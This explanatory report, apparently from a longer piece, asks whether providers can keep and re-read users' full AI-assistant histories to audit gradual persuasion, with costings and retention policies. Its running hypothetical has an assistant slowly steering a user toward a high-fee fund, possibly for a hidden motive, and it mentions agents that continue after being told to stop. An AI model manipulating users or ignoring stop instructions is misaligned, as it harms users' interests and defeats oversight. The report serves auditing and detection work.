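# Can AI assistants keep every user's full history, and what does that mean for auditing persuasion?

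## What a full history is, and what an audit of persuasion looks for

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice as well as facts, and advice can persuade. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Auditing it means finding out whether and how an assistant has changed its users in this way, and whether anyone should object. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and stores what passes through it, has most of the evidence. Influence that builds up over months is harder to find than influence visible in a single answer.

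Ruth is fifty-six, has £60,000 in savings, and wonders whether to start investing. She asks the same assistant about it in thirty conversations between January and December. In January the assistant's answer recommends keeping six months' expenses in cash and looking at cheap funds that track the whole market, and it includes a full paragraph on how much she could lose. In April a managed fund first appears, as one of four examples. In June Ruth mentions a colleague who did well out of shares, and in July, when she hesitates, the assistant's answer mentions the colleague. By October the managed fund is the only example left, and the paragraph on losses has shrunk to a sentence. In December Ruth moves £45,000 into that fund, which charges several times what a tracker would.

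An auditor who opens only the October conversation can check whether the facts are right, whether the fee appears, and whether the wording pressures Ruth. But even if all thirty conversations pass these checks, only someone who reads them in order can see the drift, or the change in Ruth's own questions from "is it safe?" to "how much?". *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from mental health. A user who raises warning signs ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the topic, while the same ten signs spread over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

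The sequence could also have an innocent explanation. Ruth may have asked for fewer warnings in May, share prices may have risen all summer, or a terser model version may have replaced the old one in August. An auditor with a dated record can check each of these, but the record won't include influences outside the conversations, such as her brother-in-law's opinions over Sunday lunch.

### The layers of the record

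The basic unit is the conversation log, the provider's stored record of what a user wrote and what the assistant answered, with the time and the model version. A user history is all of one user's logs, linked and in chronological order. In practice, Ruth's year of conversations is spread over several layers rather than kept in a single file, and the layers have gaps in different places.

| Layer | What it holds of Ruth's year | What it lacks |
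|---|---|---|
| Visible history | The conversations she can scroll back through | Whatever she deleted, and any instructions or notes the model received alongside her question |
| Server logs | The provider's own copies, with times and model versions, sometimes with scores from safety filters | Whatever the provider has deleted or never stored |
| Memory summaries | Short notes carried from one conversation to the next, such as "thinking of investing; colleague did well" | The exchange behind the note, and older versions of it |
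| Browsing record | What an assistant built into her browser stores about the pages she visits: addresses, page text, screenshots or summaries | Pages she opened in another browser or on another device |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Conversations she removed, or held in a mode that keeps them out of her visible history | For the provider, everything older than the retention window |
| Business traffic | Questions she put to her bank's chatbot, if the bank built it on the same model | Usually her name, since the provider deals with the bank's account; sometimes the text as well |

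The retention window is how long a provider keeps a log before deleting it. The window can be zero for a business customer with a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store the customer's prompts and answers. If Ruth's bank has such a contract, only the bank can add her conversations with its chatbot to the rest of her history, and only if it kept them.

Memory summaries may be short, but an audit needs them because the model receives them as part of its input. Without the note about the colleague, the July answer looks like a coincidence. An audit also needs the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider or a business places before the conversation. If somebody told the assistant to favour one fund, the instruction would most likely be there, and a log of only the user's and assistant's messages would omit it.

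De-identification means removing from a log the names and other details that could identify a person. If the provider also removes the account number, Ruth's history becomes thirty unlinked conversations. If it replaces her name with a random code and keeps the logs linked, an auditor has the history they need, but a year of linked conversations about her job, her colleague and her savings may identify her anyway. Mitchell and colleagues warn that privacy problems persist even in anonymised data, since people disclose more in free text than they may have agreed to share.

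### Keeping, reading and proving

Three questions run through any proposal to audit persuasion from stored logs, and they need different evidence.

Whether the record can be kept depends on storage, money, law and contracts, and the answer can differ for each row of the table above.

To read histories again at scale, an auditor can re-scan them, which means running a search or a classifier over stored logs. A classifier is a model that labels text, for example as manipulative or not. The most important factor is how much the classifier reads at once. If it reads one log at a time, it will pass all thirty of Ruth's, for the same reason the auditor did. To catch the drift, it has to read her history in order, or somebody has to compare its labels month by month. Sampling raises the same problem. Conversation sampling draws single conversations at random from all users, so it might return Ruth's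 October conversation and nothing else of hers. Account sampling draws users at random and takes each one's whole history.

A provider could hold every word Ruth typed and still not know why she bought the fund, because a log is a rough guide to what she believed and a poor one to why. Mitchell and colleagues say that logs of ordinary use are far more realistic than experiments but weren't designed to settle questions of cause. They add that a person may be in a state of mind without ever voicing it. Researchers address this by asking people directly. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations, offers a fairly close real counterpart to Ruth. Each participant kept the same topic and the same model through four weekly sessions but, unlike Ruth, also filled in questionnaires every week. Questionnaires don't necessarily settle cause either. *Tailored to you* (2026) tracked how close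 people felt to a model and how much they told it about themselves, session by session, but makes no causal claim about the link between the two.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. An assistant that talks Ruth into keeping an emergency reserve by explaining why she needs one is persuading her rationally, which is unobjectionable. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

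That is one position in a long dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sets out several families of definition with counterexamples to each, and reports a minority view that no definition will work. For an auditor, the main competing ideas are that manipulation involves a hidden aim, bypasses the person's judgement, or harms their interests. These ideas differ a good deal in how much an auditor can check from text.

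**Hidden aim.** *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as a system quietly pushing what a user believes, feels or decides toward a goal it hides from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also says that manipulation probably has to be covert. It classes influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and as coercion if the person knows and does not assent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises guilt trips as a problem for tying manipulation too closely to covertness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds nagging and peer pressure. The target of these tactics usually knows exactly what the other party wants, but most people would still call them manipulation.

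The practical problem is worse than the philosophical one, because an auditor can't tell the aim from the answer alone. Ruth's October conversation is manipulation under this definition if the provider earns a commission on the managed fund, but the same words may just be bad advice if the provider earns nothing and the fund came up because of a quirk of training. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used Ruth's exact question, "Should I start investing?", in an experiment on hidden incentives, with a commercial motive behind the harmful version. The researchers knew the motive because they had supplied it. Smith and colleagues note that steering can also emerge from training without any malicious instruction, in which case an auditor has no instruction to find.

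An audit of persuasion can look for **bypassed judgement**. A strict definition covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but almost nothing that happens in a chat window, while a loose one covers any influence that does not work through reasons, including graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to an interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds neither definition satisfactory. Still, text helps most with this part of an audit, because false claims, invented deadlines, and appeals to fear or guilt appear in the text, where a classifier can label them. Akbulut and colleagues count such cues in the model's answers to measure what they call process harm, the harm in the attempt itself.

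A count of appeals misses how facts were selected and how the appeals affected Ruth's thinking. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. Every sentence Ruth read about the fund may likewise have been accurate. An appeal to fear might also make one reader careful and another rash, and the count doesn't distinguish between these effects.

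**Harm to the person's interests.** *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) singles out as especially worrying cases where an assistant subverts a user's deliberation in a non-transparent way and the outcome could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. An auditor could partly check for this using the fund's fees alone. Proving actual harm is much harder. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply it, an auditor would need to know how Ruth would have fared without the assistant. Comparing her with how she was in January isn't enough, since people change over a year anyway, often for the better. Someone also has to decide whether having £45,000 in a managed fund is a harm at all, and whether the answer changes if the fund does well. The Stanford Encyclopedia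 of Philosophy makes the more basic objection that manipulation sometimes benefits its target and can still be wrong.

Many accounts of manipulation also require intent, which software doesn't have in the everyday sense. Carroll and colleagues propose a weaker definition, under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This is meant to separate chance lapses from systematic patterns, and a large archive helps with that more than with any of the other criteria. One odd recommendation to Ruth could be an accident, but the same drift toward the same fund in thousands of histories is hard to explain by chance. It would not show a plan either, since a fund that was popular in the training data might produce the same drift.

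For audits, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by hiding its aim or by bypassing the person's judgement. This definition combines the first two ideas and leaves harm to be measured separately. Manipulation is gradual when it is spread over many conversations, each of which may look harmless alone. Shen and colleagues allow for this in their taxonomy, where an assistant can adapt to a person in one shot, within a session, or over the long run. Mitchell and colleagues consider persuasion spread across sessions harder to detect than persuasion within a single session. Ruth's logs show the drift over her year but not the reason for it, so it remains unclear whether it was gradual manipulation.

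### Who audits, and what they have to show

An auditor may need to show that a pattern exists, that the assistant caused it, and that it breaks a rule. Few auditors can show all three.

The provider is best placed to audit persuasion. It holds most layers of a user's history and can run experiments on its own service. For instance, it could give a random half of its users a version of the model that always states fees and risks, then compare what the two halves go on to ask. This is about as close as anyone will get to seeing what the same user would have asked after talking to a different version of the model. But the provider also has the least to gain from publishing the results. Carroll and colleagues make this point about recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, noting that outside researchers need the owner's permission to monitor them and that owners rarely grant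 it when the findings could damage their reputation.

An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests models under contract or by agreement, typically works with prompts it wrote and people it recruited. It can show what a model can do and, with a control group, how the model affected the people tested. These tests don't show whether the same thing happened to Ruth. Academics can run the same kind of experiment, but to study ordinary use they depend on transcripts that users have published or donated because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data. People who donate a year of conversations are unlikely to be typical users.

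What a regulator must prove depends on the rule it is enforcing. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, and providers that sign the code must work out how it could arise in practice. Evidence of a pattern would be relevant to that assessment even without proof about Ruth herself.

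The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is far more demanding. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the ..." of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Akbulut and colleagues note that the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Lawyers disagree about intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a high threshold with cumulative conditions, but says the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the Commission as requiring, for purposefully manipulative techniques, that the provider or the business deploying the system intended significant harm. The words "or the effect"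 favour the first reading, though "purposefully" leaves some room for the second. Under either reading, a regulator taking up Ruth's case needs evidence that isn't in her conversation logs. If effect is enough, it needs a comparison showing that the assistant changed, or was likely to change, what she did with her money. If intent is required, it needs the provider's or the bank's internal documents.

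## Calculation: the cost of storing and re-reading everything

Suppose each of Ruth's thirty conversations has ten exchanges (a message and its reply), and each exchange takes 2 kilobytes (KB). Her whole year then comes to 600 KB, less than a photo from her phone. The calculations below scale this up to everyone who uses ChatGPT. They help assess whether a provider can store and re-read the record, but not whether the assistant influenced Ruth.

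### How many messages there are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most reliable message count, based on OpenAI's own data. Users sent 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. By July about 700 million people were using the service each week, or roughly 26 messages per person a week. The count covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it excludes business and university accounts, as well as other companies' chatbots, such as a bank's.

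OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer daily message count. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's running list, still gives "more than 2.5 billion" as the latest official figure. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, gave a more recent user count of 1.2 billion a week in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI*. If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the daily total is now 2.5 billion × 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3 billion.

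The 4.3 billion figure could well be too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start. Raising everyone's use by half would give about 6.5 billion. But 200 million of the current users joined in the last two months, and new users send fewer messages. The calculations below use 4.3 billion, and few of the conclusions would change if the true figure were 50% higher.

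### Storing the text

At 2 KB each, the 2.5 billion exchanges a day recorded in mid-2025 would take up 5 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes) a day, or 1.8 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes) a year. At 4.3 billion exchanges a day, the totals would be 8.6 TB a day and 3.1 PB a year.

The 2 KB figure is an assumption, and it is slightly low. It allows about 375 English words for the question and answer together, and many answers are longer. Arabic letters take two bytes each in the usual encoding, compared with one for English letters, and OpenAI counts Arabic among the leading languages on ChatGPT. Assuming 10 KB instead would multiply the results in this part by five.

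Amazon charges large customers $0.021 per gigabyte a month for ordinary, instantly available cloud storage, according to Cloudian, a storage company. At that rate, storing one copy of a year's text costs about $800,000 a year, and storing three copies in different places costs about $2.4 million. Amazon's cheapest archive class costs roughly $37,000 a year per copy, but retrieving data can take up to two days.

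Storage costs would not stop a provider from keeping the text. The cost grows with every year kept, but even storing three copies of five years' text would cost about $12 million a year. A year of all users' conversations would also add only about half a percent to the data on OpenAI's internal platform, which Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) put at over 600 PB in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*.

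### Images, voice, agents and web pages

Text is cheap to store compared with the other material an assistant might keep. The table applies the same storage rate to that other material. Each figure is the cost of storing one copy of a full year's material for twelve months.

| Material | Assumption | Volume in a year | One copy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 4.3 billion exchanges a day, 2 KB each | 3.1 PB | $0.8 million |
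| Generated images | 1.5 billion a week, 1 MB each | 78 PB | $20 million |
| Voice recordings | 250 million people, 30 minutes a week, 180 KB a minute | 70 PB | $18 million |
| Uploaded files | One exchange in 50 carries 1 MB | 31 PB | $8 million |
| Agent records, text only | 100 million tasks a day, 500 KB each | 18 PB | $5 million |
| Agent records with screenshots | The same tasks, with 100 screenshots of 200 KB | 748 PB | $190 million |
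| Browsing, addresses only | 1 billion users, 100 pages a day, 100 bytes each | 3.7 PB | $0.9 million |
| Browsing, page text | The same pages, 10 KB each | 365 PB | $92 million |
| Browsing, screenshots | The same pages, 200 KB each | 7,300 PB | $1.8 billion |

The numbers of images and voice users come from Fry's interview. The file sizes, the minutes and everything about agents and browsing are assumptions, and the billion people browsing through an assistant are hypothetical.

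Images, voice and files together take up nearly sixty times as much space as the text but still cost under $50 million a year to store. Storage for agents, which are assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves, is harder to estimate. One task can involve reading dozens of pages and running code, so its record may be hundreds of times longer than an ordinary exchange. The record's size depends most on whether the provider keeps screenshots.

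Browsing is where cost begins to bind. A list of addresses costs about as much as the chats. It would show that Ruth looked at the managed fund's page on a given evening, though not what the page said to her, and pages change. Storing the text fixes that for $92 million, and for a good deal less if the provider keeps one copy of a page that a million people have read. (This works for a news article, and badly for a page made up for one visitor, which is the page an auditor of persuasion would most like to see.)

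Screenshots come in at 20 PB a day, enough to equal OpenAI's entire 600 PB platform every thirty days. Moving data on this scale is possible. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* reports that OpenAI moved 600 PB from one cloud to another in two months, an average of 10 PB a day. But screenshots would arrive twice as fast, permanently, and three copies would cost $5.5 billion a year. A provider could put them in the cheapest archive for under $90 million a copy, but nobody could retrieve them quickly.

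Storing a 500-byte summary of each page instead would take only 18 PB a year, but a model would have to read every page to write the summaries. At the lowest price in the next part, that reading would cost about $4.6 billion a year, well over the price of storing one copy of the screenshots. Summaries make sense where the assistant is reading the page for the user anyway.

Voice poses the same problem. If a provider kept only the audio, an auditor would have to transcribe it before running any text classifier. At OpenAI's cheapest listed rate of $0.003 a minute, transcribing the 390 billion minutes a year assumed here would cost $1.2 billion, compared with $18 million to store the recordings. Saving the transcript at the time of the conversation avoids this.

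### Reading everything once

Language models process text in tokens, chunks of roughly three-quarters of a word, and providers charge per million tokens. At 500 tokens per exchange, the mid-2025 volume comes to 456 trillion tokens a year, and today's estimated volume comes to about 785 trillion.

OpenAI's current price list has three sizes of GPT-6: Luna (small), Sol (larger) and Astra (the flagship). The company charges half price for jobs that can wait to be run in batches. At that rate, a million input tokens cost $0.05 with Luna, $1 with Sol and $5 with Astra.

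| What the model reads | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, once, at the mid-2025 volume | $23 million | $456 million | $2.3 billion |
| One year, once, at today's estimated volume | $39 million | $785 million | $3.9 billion |
| Each user's last 90 days, re-read every month | $118 million | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| Each user's last 90 days, re-read every day | $3.5 billion | $71 billion | $353 billion |

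These prices cover only reading. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so a ten-token label on each exchange adds a tenth to the bill. The classifier's instructions add more, especially if it reads one exchange at a time with a page of instructions for each.

Prices have been falling so fast that the figures here may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was lowering the price of the previous Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Reading a year of history once, at today's volume, would have cost nearly $800 million before that cut and about $160 million after it. With the new Luna, it costs $79 million at full price, or half that in batches. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives classifying customer interactions as an example of a job that can now become economical to run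 broadly. OpenAI was selling the model when it made that claim, but the cost estimates above support it.

List prices probably overstate what a provider would pay, since they presumably include a margin. One pass is also affordable because the provider has already done similar work. The assistant's model had to process Ruth's message to write each reply, usually along with the earlier part of the conversation, so rereading the year with a small model adds only modestly to the computing the company has already paid for. The main drawback may be that the scan uses chips that would otherwise serve paying customers.

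### Why slow change costs more

To catch Ruth's drift, a model has to see January and October together, and it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's technical page, gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. The average weekly user's year comes to about 650,000, so it fits in one reading with room to spare, although a heavy user's would not. Ruth's thirty conversations are 150,000 tokens. OpenAI doubles the input price for long prompts, and even at the doubled rate Astra could read her whole year for $1.50 and Luna for a cent and a half. (Fitting the text in is no guarantee that a model notices a paragraph shrinking over ten months; error rates are a matter of their own.)

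Reading a year of conversations once, in order, costs at most about twice as much as reading it in pieces. Catching drift early costs much more. An auditor who reads everything in December finds the drift after Ruth has moved her £45,000. To find it in time, an auditor has to check repeatedly, and each check has to include enough of the past to show a change. If a model re-reads each user's last 90 days every day, it reads every exchange 90 times, which costs 90 times as much as reading everything once. With Luna, that is $3.5 billion a year, or perhaps $7 billion if the long-prompt rate applies.

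OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input the model has recently processed, but only when the new prompt starts with the same words as the old one. A 90-day window drops its oldest day every morning, so its start keeps changing and the discount doesn't apply. Re-reading less often saves more. Monthly re-reading cuts the Luna bill to $118 million, but problems may be found up to a month late, which may be acceptable for Ruth's kind of problem.

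Sherwood News (2026) reported OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 as over $20 billion, and press reports have since put it much higher. One Luna pass would cost 0.2% of $20 billion. Daily re-reading with Luna would cost around 18%, which no company would spend on an audit unless forced to. With Sol, it would cost more than three times the $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Storing even the browsing screenshots in three copies would cost under 1% of that.

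### Cheaper ways to follow a user over time

Nobody would build the 90-fold version. Engineers have several ways to avoid re-reading old text, all of which discard some information.

To keep a running summary of each user, a model reads the previous summary and the day's new conversations at the end of each day, then writes an updated summary. If each summary is 500 tokens long, using Luna for 1.2 billion users would cost about $105 million a year, with $50 million for reading and $55 million for writing. That is 3% of the cost of daily re-reading.

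Summaries leave out details that an audit needs. "Discussed funds and risk" is a fair account of both Ruth's January conversation and her October one. The drift was in the length of the warning and the number of alternatives mentioned, and a summariser drops this sort of detail first unless instructed to keep it. Omissions are a bigger problem, because no summary records that an answer failed to mention the fee. Once the full text is gone, an auditor who thinks of a better question in November can't go back and check the January conversation.

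An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An auditor can use embeddings to find more examples like a known bad one, or to measure how much the answers to one user have changed over time, without having a language model reread the text. Xu and colleagues describe a similar method in OpenAI's data agent, an internal tool for staff, which uses embeddings to look up relevant information about the company's tables instead of scanning raw logs. This is evidence that the method works at scale, but not that OpenAI applies it to chats.

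An embedding of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes 6 KB, three times the size of the exchange it represents, so shorter embeddings are likely in practice. Embeddings also blur details. "The fund charges 0.2%" and "the fund charges 2%" will probably have similar embeddings, even though that difference is most of what matters in Ruth's case.

**Staged classifiers.** A cheap model reads everything, and a more expensive one reads only what the first flags. Suppose Luna reads the year's histories for $39 million and flags 1% of accounts. Astra then reads those 12 million histories in full, which costs about $78 million at the long-prompt rate. The total is about $117 million, compared with $7.8 billion for having Astra read every history.

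But Astra reads only what Luna flags. If the first stage looks for pressure or false claims in single answers, Ruth's account never reaches the second. The saving also depends on how many flags an account needs to qualify for the expensive reading. The average user has about 1,300 exchanges a year, so a first stage that flags just one exchange in a hundred would give that user thirteen flags. If one flag were enough, almost every account would qualify. The first stage therefore has to rank whole accounts, which requires some measure of change.

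The most promising way to detect gradual manipulation is probably to read each exchange once, when it is new, and store a set of scores, such as how many products the answer named, how much of it dealt with losses, and whether it mentioned fees. Twenty one-byte scores for every exchange take up about 31 TB a year, which costs about $8,000 to store. A program can compare January's scores with October's for every user every day at almost no cost, because the comparison doesn't need a language model. Ruth's shrinking paragraph would show up as a falling score.

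This removes most of the factor of 90, but only for things somebody thought to score. Answering a new question requires another pass over the original text, which costs $39 million and is possible only if the provider has kept the text. This is the best practical argument for keeping the logs as well as the scores.

A version of the pipeline already exists. To study what people use ChatGPT for, Chatterji and colleagues ran five model-based classifiers over a sample of about 1.1 million messages, classifying each message individually. An automatic filter had first removed personal details, and no human read the messages. At 500 tokens per message, Luna could repeat the classifiers' reading today for about $140, and the cost would still be trivial with a good deal of surrounding conversation added.

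### From a stored log to one that someone can read

A provider that holds every log may still be unable to give an auditor Ruth's logs for the year by Friday, because retrieving them requires several ordinary pieces of engineering.

Compression usually shrinks plain text to a third or a quarter of its size, so the year's 3.1 PB might become 1 PB. Images and sound are already compressed and barely shrink further. The provider can also save each version of a long system prompt once and record which version applied to each exchange, as long as it never loses the saved versions.

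**Offline storage** is cheaper but slower to read. Fetching the whole year's text from Amazon's cheapest archive would cost only about $8,000 if the auditor can wait two days, a delay that would be acceptable for a yearly audit but not a daily one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges for requests, retrieval and transfers as well as for space, so a provider would pack its 4.3 billion daily exchanges into large bundles, probably in order of arrival, rather than save each one as a separate file.

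That order scatters Ruth's exchanges over a year of bundles, mixed with everybody else's. To read her history, someone needs an **index** that records where each piece is, or has to sort more than a trillion exchanges by account. OpenAI charges customers $0.10 per gigabyte a day for files its search tool can use, which gives a rough idea of what ready-to-search storage can cost. At that rate, the year's text would cost about $115 million, over a hundred times the price of plain storage. This is a retail price for a convenient service, and a provider could surely do it for much less.

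People also have to find the right data and check that it is reliable. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's platform has 70,000 datasets, and that finding the correct table can be among the slowest parts of an analysis. One employee complained of near-identical tables, only some of which include logged-out users. In another case, the recorded use of one feature fell because of a logging fault that began in November 2025. An auditor could not have told from the table alone that the fall didn't reflect a change in users' behaviour. Finding and checking data takes staff time that isn't included in the storage bill, and this preparation became a point of dispute when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over logs.

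**Encryption** adds little to the cost if the provider holds the keys, because its own classifiers can decrypt the text. If only Ruth's device holds the key, the provider can store her history indefinitely but cannot scan it. A middle option is for the provider to give each account its own key and log every use, which slows a scan of a billion accounts but records who read what.

Separate keys also help with deletion, which is harder than storage. When Ruth deletes her July conversation, the provider has to find it in the main store, in the copies elsewhere and in the backups. If the backup is a large bundle in an offline archive, removing one conversation means fetching and rewriting the bundle. With a separate key for each conversation, the provider can destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Older versions of a file are also easy to forget. If a customer turns on AWS's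 versioning feature, an overwritten log can survive as an older version, and AWS bills the customer for each version retained.

The provider also made a search index, an embedding, a row of scores and a running summary from the conversation, and the summary mentions a colleague who made money on shares. Destroying the key to July leaves all of these in place unless someone has recorded which conversations they came from. To remove July from the summary properly, a model has to rewrite it from the remaining conversations, which is possible only if the provider still has them.

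## What providers keep, what they delete, and what the law requires

Whether an auditor can find a complete record of Ruth's year of conversations depends mostly on which assistant she used and which settings she left unchanged. Providers decide what to keep, within laws that can require them to retain or delete data. The evidence in this section is about whether records are kept and, to a lesser degree, who may read them, but not whether they can prove persuasion.

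### Ordinary, deleted and temporary chats

Consumer assistants differ mainly in how long they keep chats that users don't delete. ChatGPT keeps them indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and xAI (2025) set the same rule for Grok. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets no fixed period for Claude, only "as long as reasonably necessary". Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft also had an 18-month default for the Copilot app it offered before August 2026.

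Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. Providers keep this data for less time. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period, with exceptions.

| Service | Source and date | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | What can last longer |
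|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, undated | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; data held for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Anthropic, undated | No fixed period | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | De-identified training copies, 5 years; flagged chats, 2 years; their safety scores, 7 years |
| Gemini | Google, 13 October 2026 | 18 months by default | No period given | 72 hours | Chats read by human reviewers, 3 years |
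| Copilot, older app | Microsoft, undated | 18 months by default | No period given | No separate period given | No longer period given |
| Copilot, app from 18 August 2026 | Microsoft, 2026 | No period given | No period given | No separate period given | No longer period given |
| Grok | xAI, 12 May 2025 | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; data held for safety, security or legal reasons |
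| OpenAI API | OpenAI, undated | Up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Depends on the feature | Not applicable | Data held by law or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Anthropic, undated | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Not applicable | Data held by law or to enforce the usage policy |

Meta AI doesn't fit the table well because Meta's general privacy policy, at least in the version in force at the end of 2025, set no fixed retention period and let the company decide case by case how long it needed information.

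Nearly every retention period in the table is a maximum, but an auditor needs a guaranteed minimum. A provider that promises to delete a chat "within 30 days" may delete it the same day. Users' training choices also matter less than people might expect. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training still has a full visible history, and Anthropic's five-year period applies only to users who let it train on their chats.

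Anthropic also keeps flagged chats for up to two years, but these are the wrong chats for auditing persuasion, because its safety systems flag apparent violations of its usage policy, mostly misuse by the user. Ruth has done nothing wrong, so if the assistant was steering her, a system built to detect misuse such as requests for weapons instructions probably wouldn't flag the chat. Anthropic keeps the classifier scores five years longer than the text, so an auditor in year four could learn that a chat was flagged but not what anyone wrote in it.

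These are also only the providers' stated policies. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk then promised to delete all user data uploaded until then, but it remained unclear how customers could verify the deletion. So a provider may hold far more data than its users suppose, and its chief executive may order an archive deleted within days.

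### Business traffic and the case for a longer look

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider's safety systems check each request as it arrives and then discard it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now say this approach misses some safety problems.

Anthropic acted first, requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, including from businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each may look unremarkable by itself. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum, which is one of the few real minimums in any of these policies. The list of covered models now extends to Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily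 return to zero retention while the company builds a replacement.

OpenAI kept zero data retention, but it acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Its solution is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

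The same argument supports keeping Ruth's thirty conversations together. Anthropic and OpenAI made it despite good commercial reasons not to, but they were writing about misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says its monitoring looks for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, among other things. OpenAI also includes agents that continue after someone tells them to stop. Neither company mentions an assistant that gradually persuades a bank's customers to buy an expensive fund, and a 30-day window would be a poor way to catch one.

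The replacement systems also change who holds the evidence. Under Anthropic's design, the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. This makes sense if the danger is a hacker with a stolen password. But if Ruth's bank told the chatbot to favour the fund, the bank holds the logs, receives the alerts and decides whether anyone else hears about them.

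Zero retention has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some API features store conversations until the customer deletes them, even with zero retention on. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer, with written notice, to investigate severe risks. When staff use ChatGPT at work, their employer often decides how long OpenAI keeps the data, because OpenAI gives Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers that control.

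### What a browser assistant keeps of a page

When Ruth asks Gemini in Chrome about a fund's web page, Google collects the address and content of that page and of any other tab she has shared. If she asks it to find a page she visited last week, it also collects the relevant addresses from her history. Google saves information from these sites to her Gemini activity, normally for 18 months. But Google says it logs the page content only "temporarily", without specifying how many days, and that content never appears in the activity she can see.

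An auditor might therefore know in November that Ruth asked about the managed fund's page in July and what the assistant answered, but not what was on the page. The assistant could have given the same answer by repeating the page's claim that the fund was "low risk", in which case the page is at least partly at fault, or by leaving out a warning that the page had in bold, in which case the assistant is at fault.

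Microsoft's Copilot Vision lets the assistant see what is on the user's screen, including in the Edge browser. Microsoft doesn't store the screenshots after the session ends, though it may save a text transcript. An auditor would therefore have at most a transcript, without the images it refers to.

Other browsers have different rules about what they store and where. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it sent page content to its servers to be summarised, deleted the content straight afterwards and kept the summaries for about a week. The "browser memories" drawn from those summaries could be kept longer. Perplexity's Comet, launched the same year, stored browsing history mainly on the user's device and sent page content to the company's servers when a question required it. Both products were new, and their rules may well have changed. Providers are still likely to discard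 page content, because they have little use for it once the assistant has answered, and it is the bulkiest and most sensitive part of the record.

### What remains of Ruth's year

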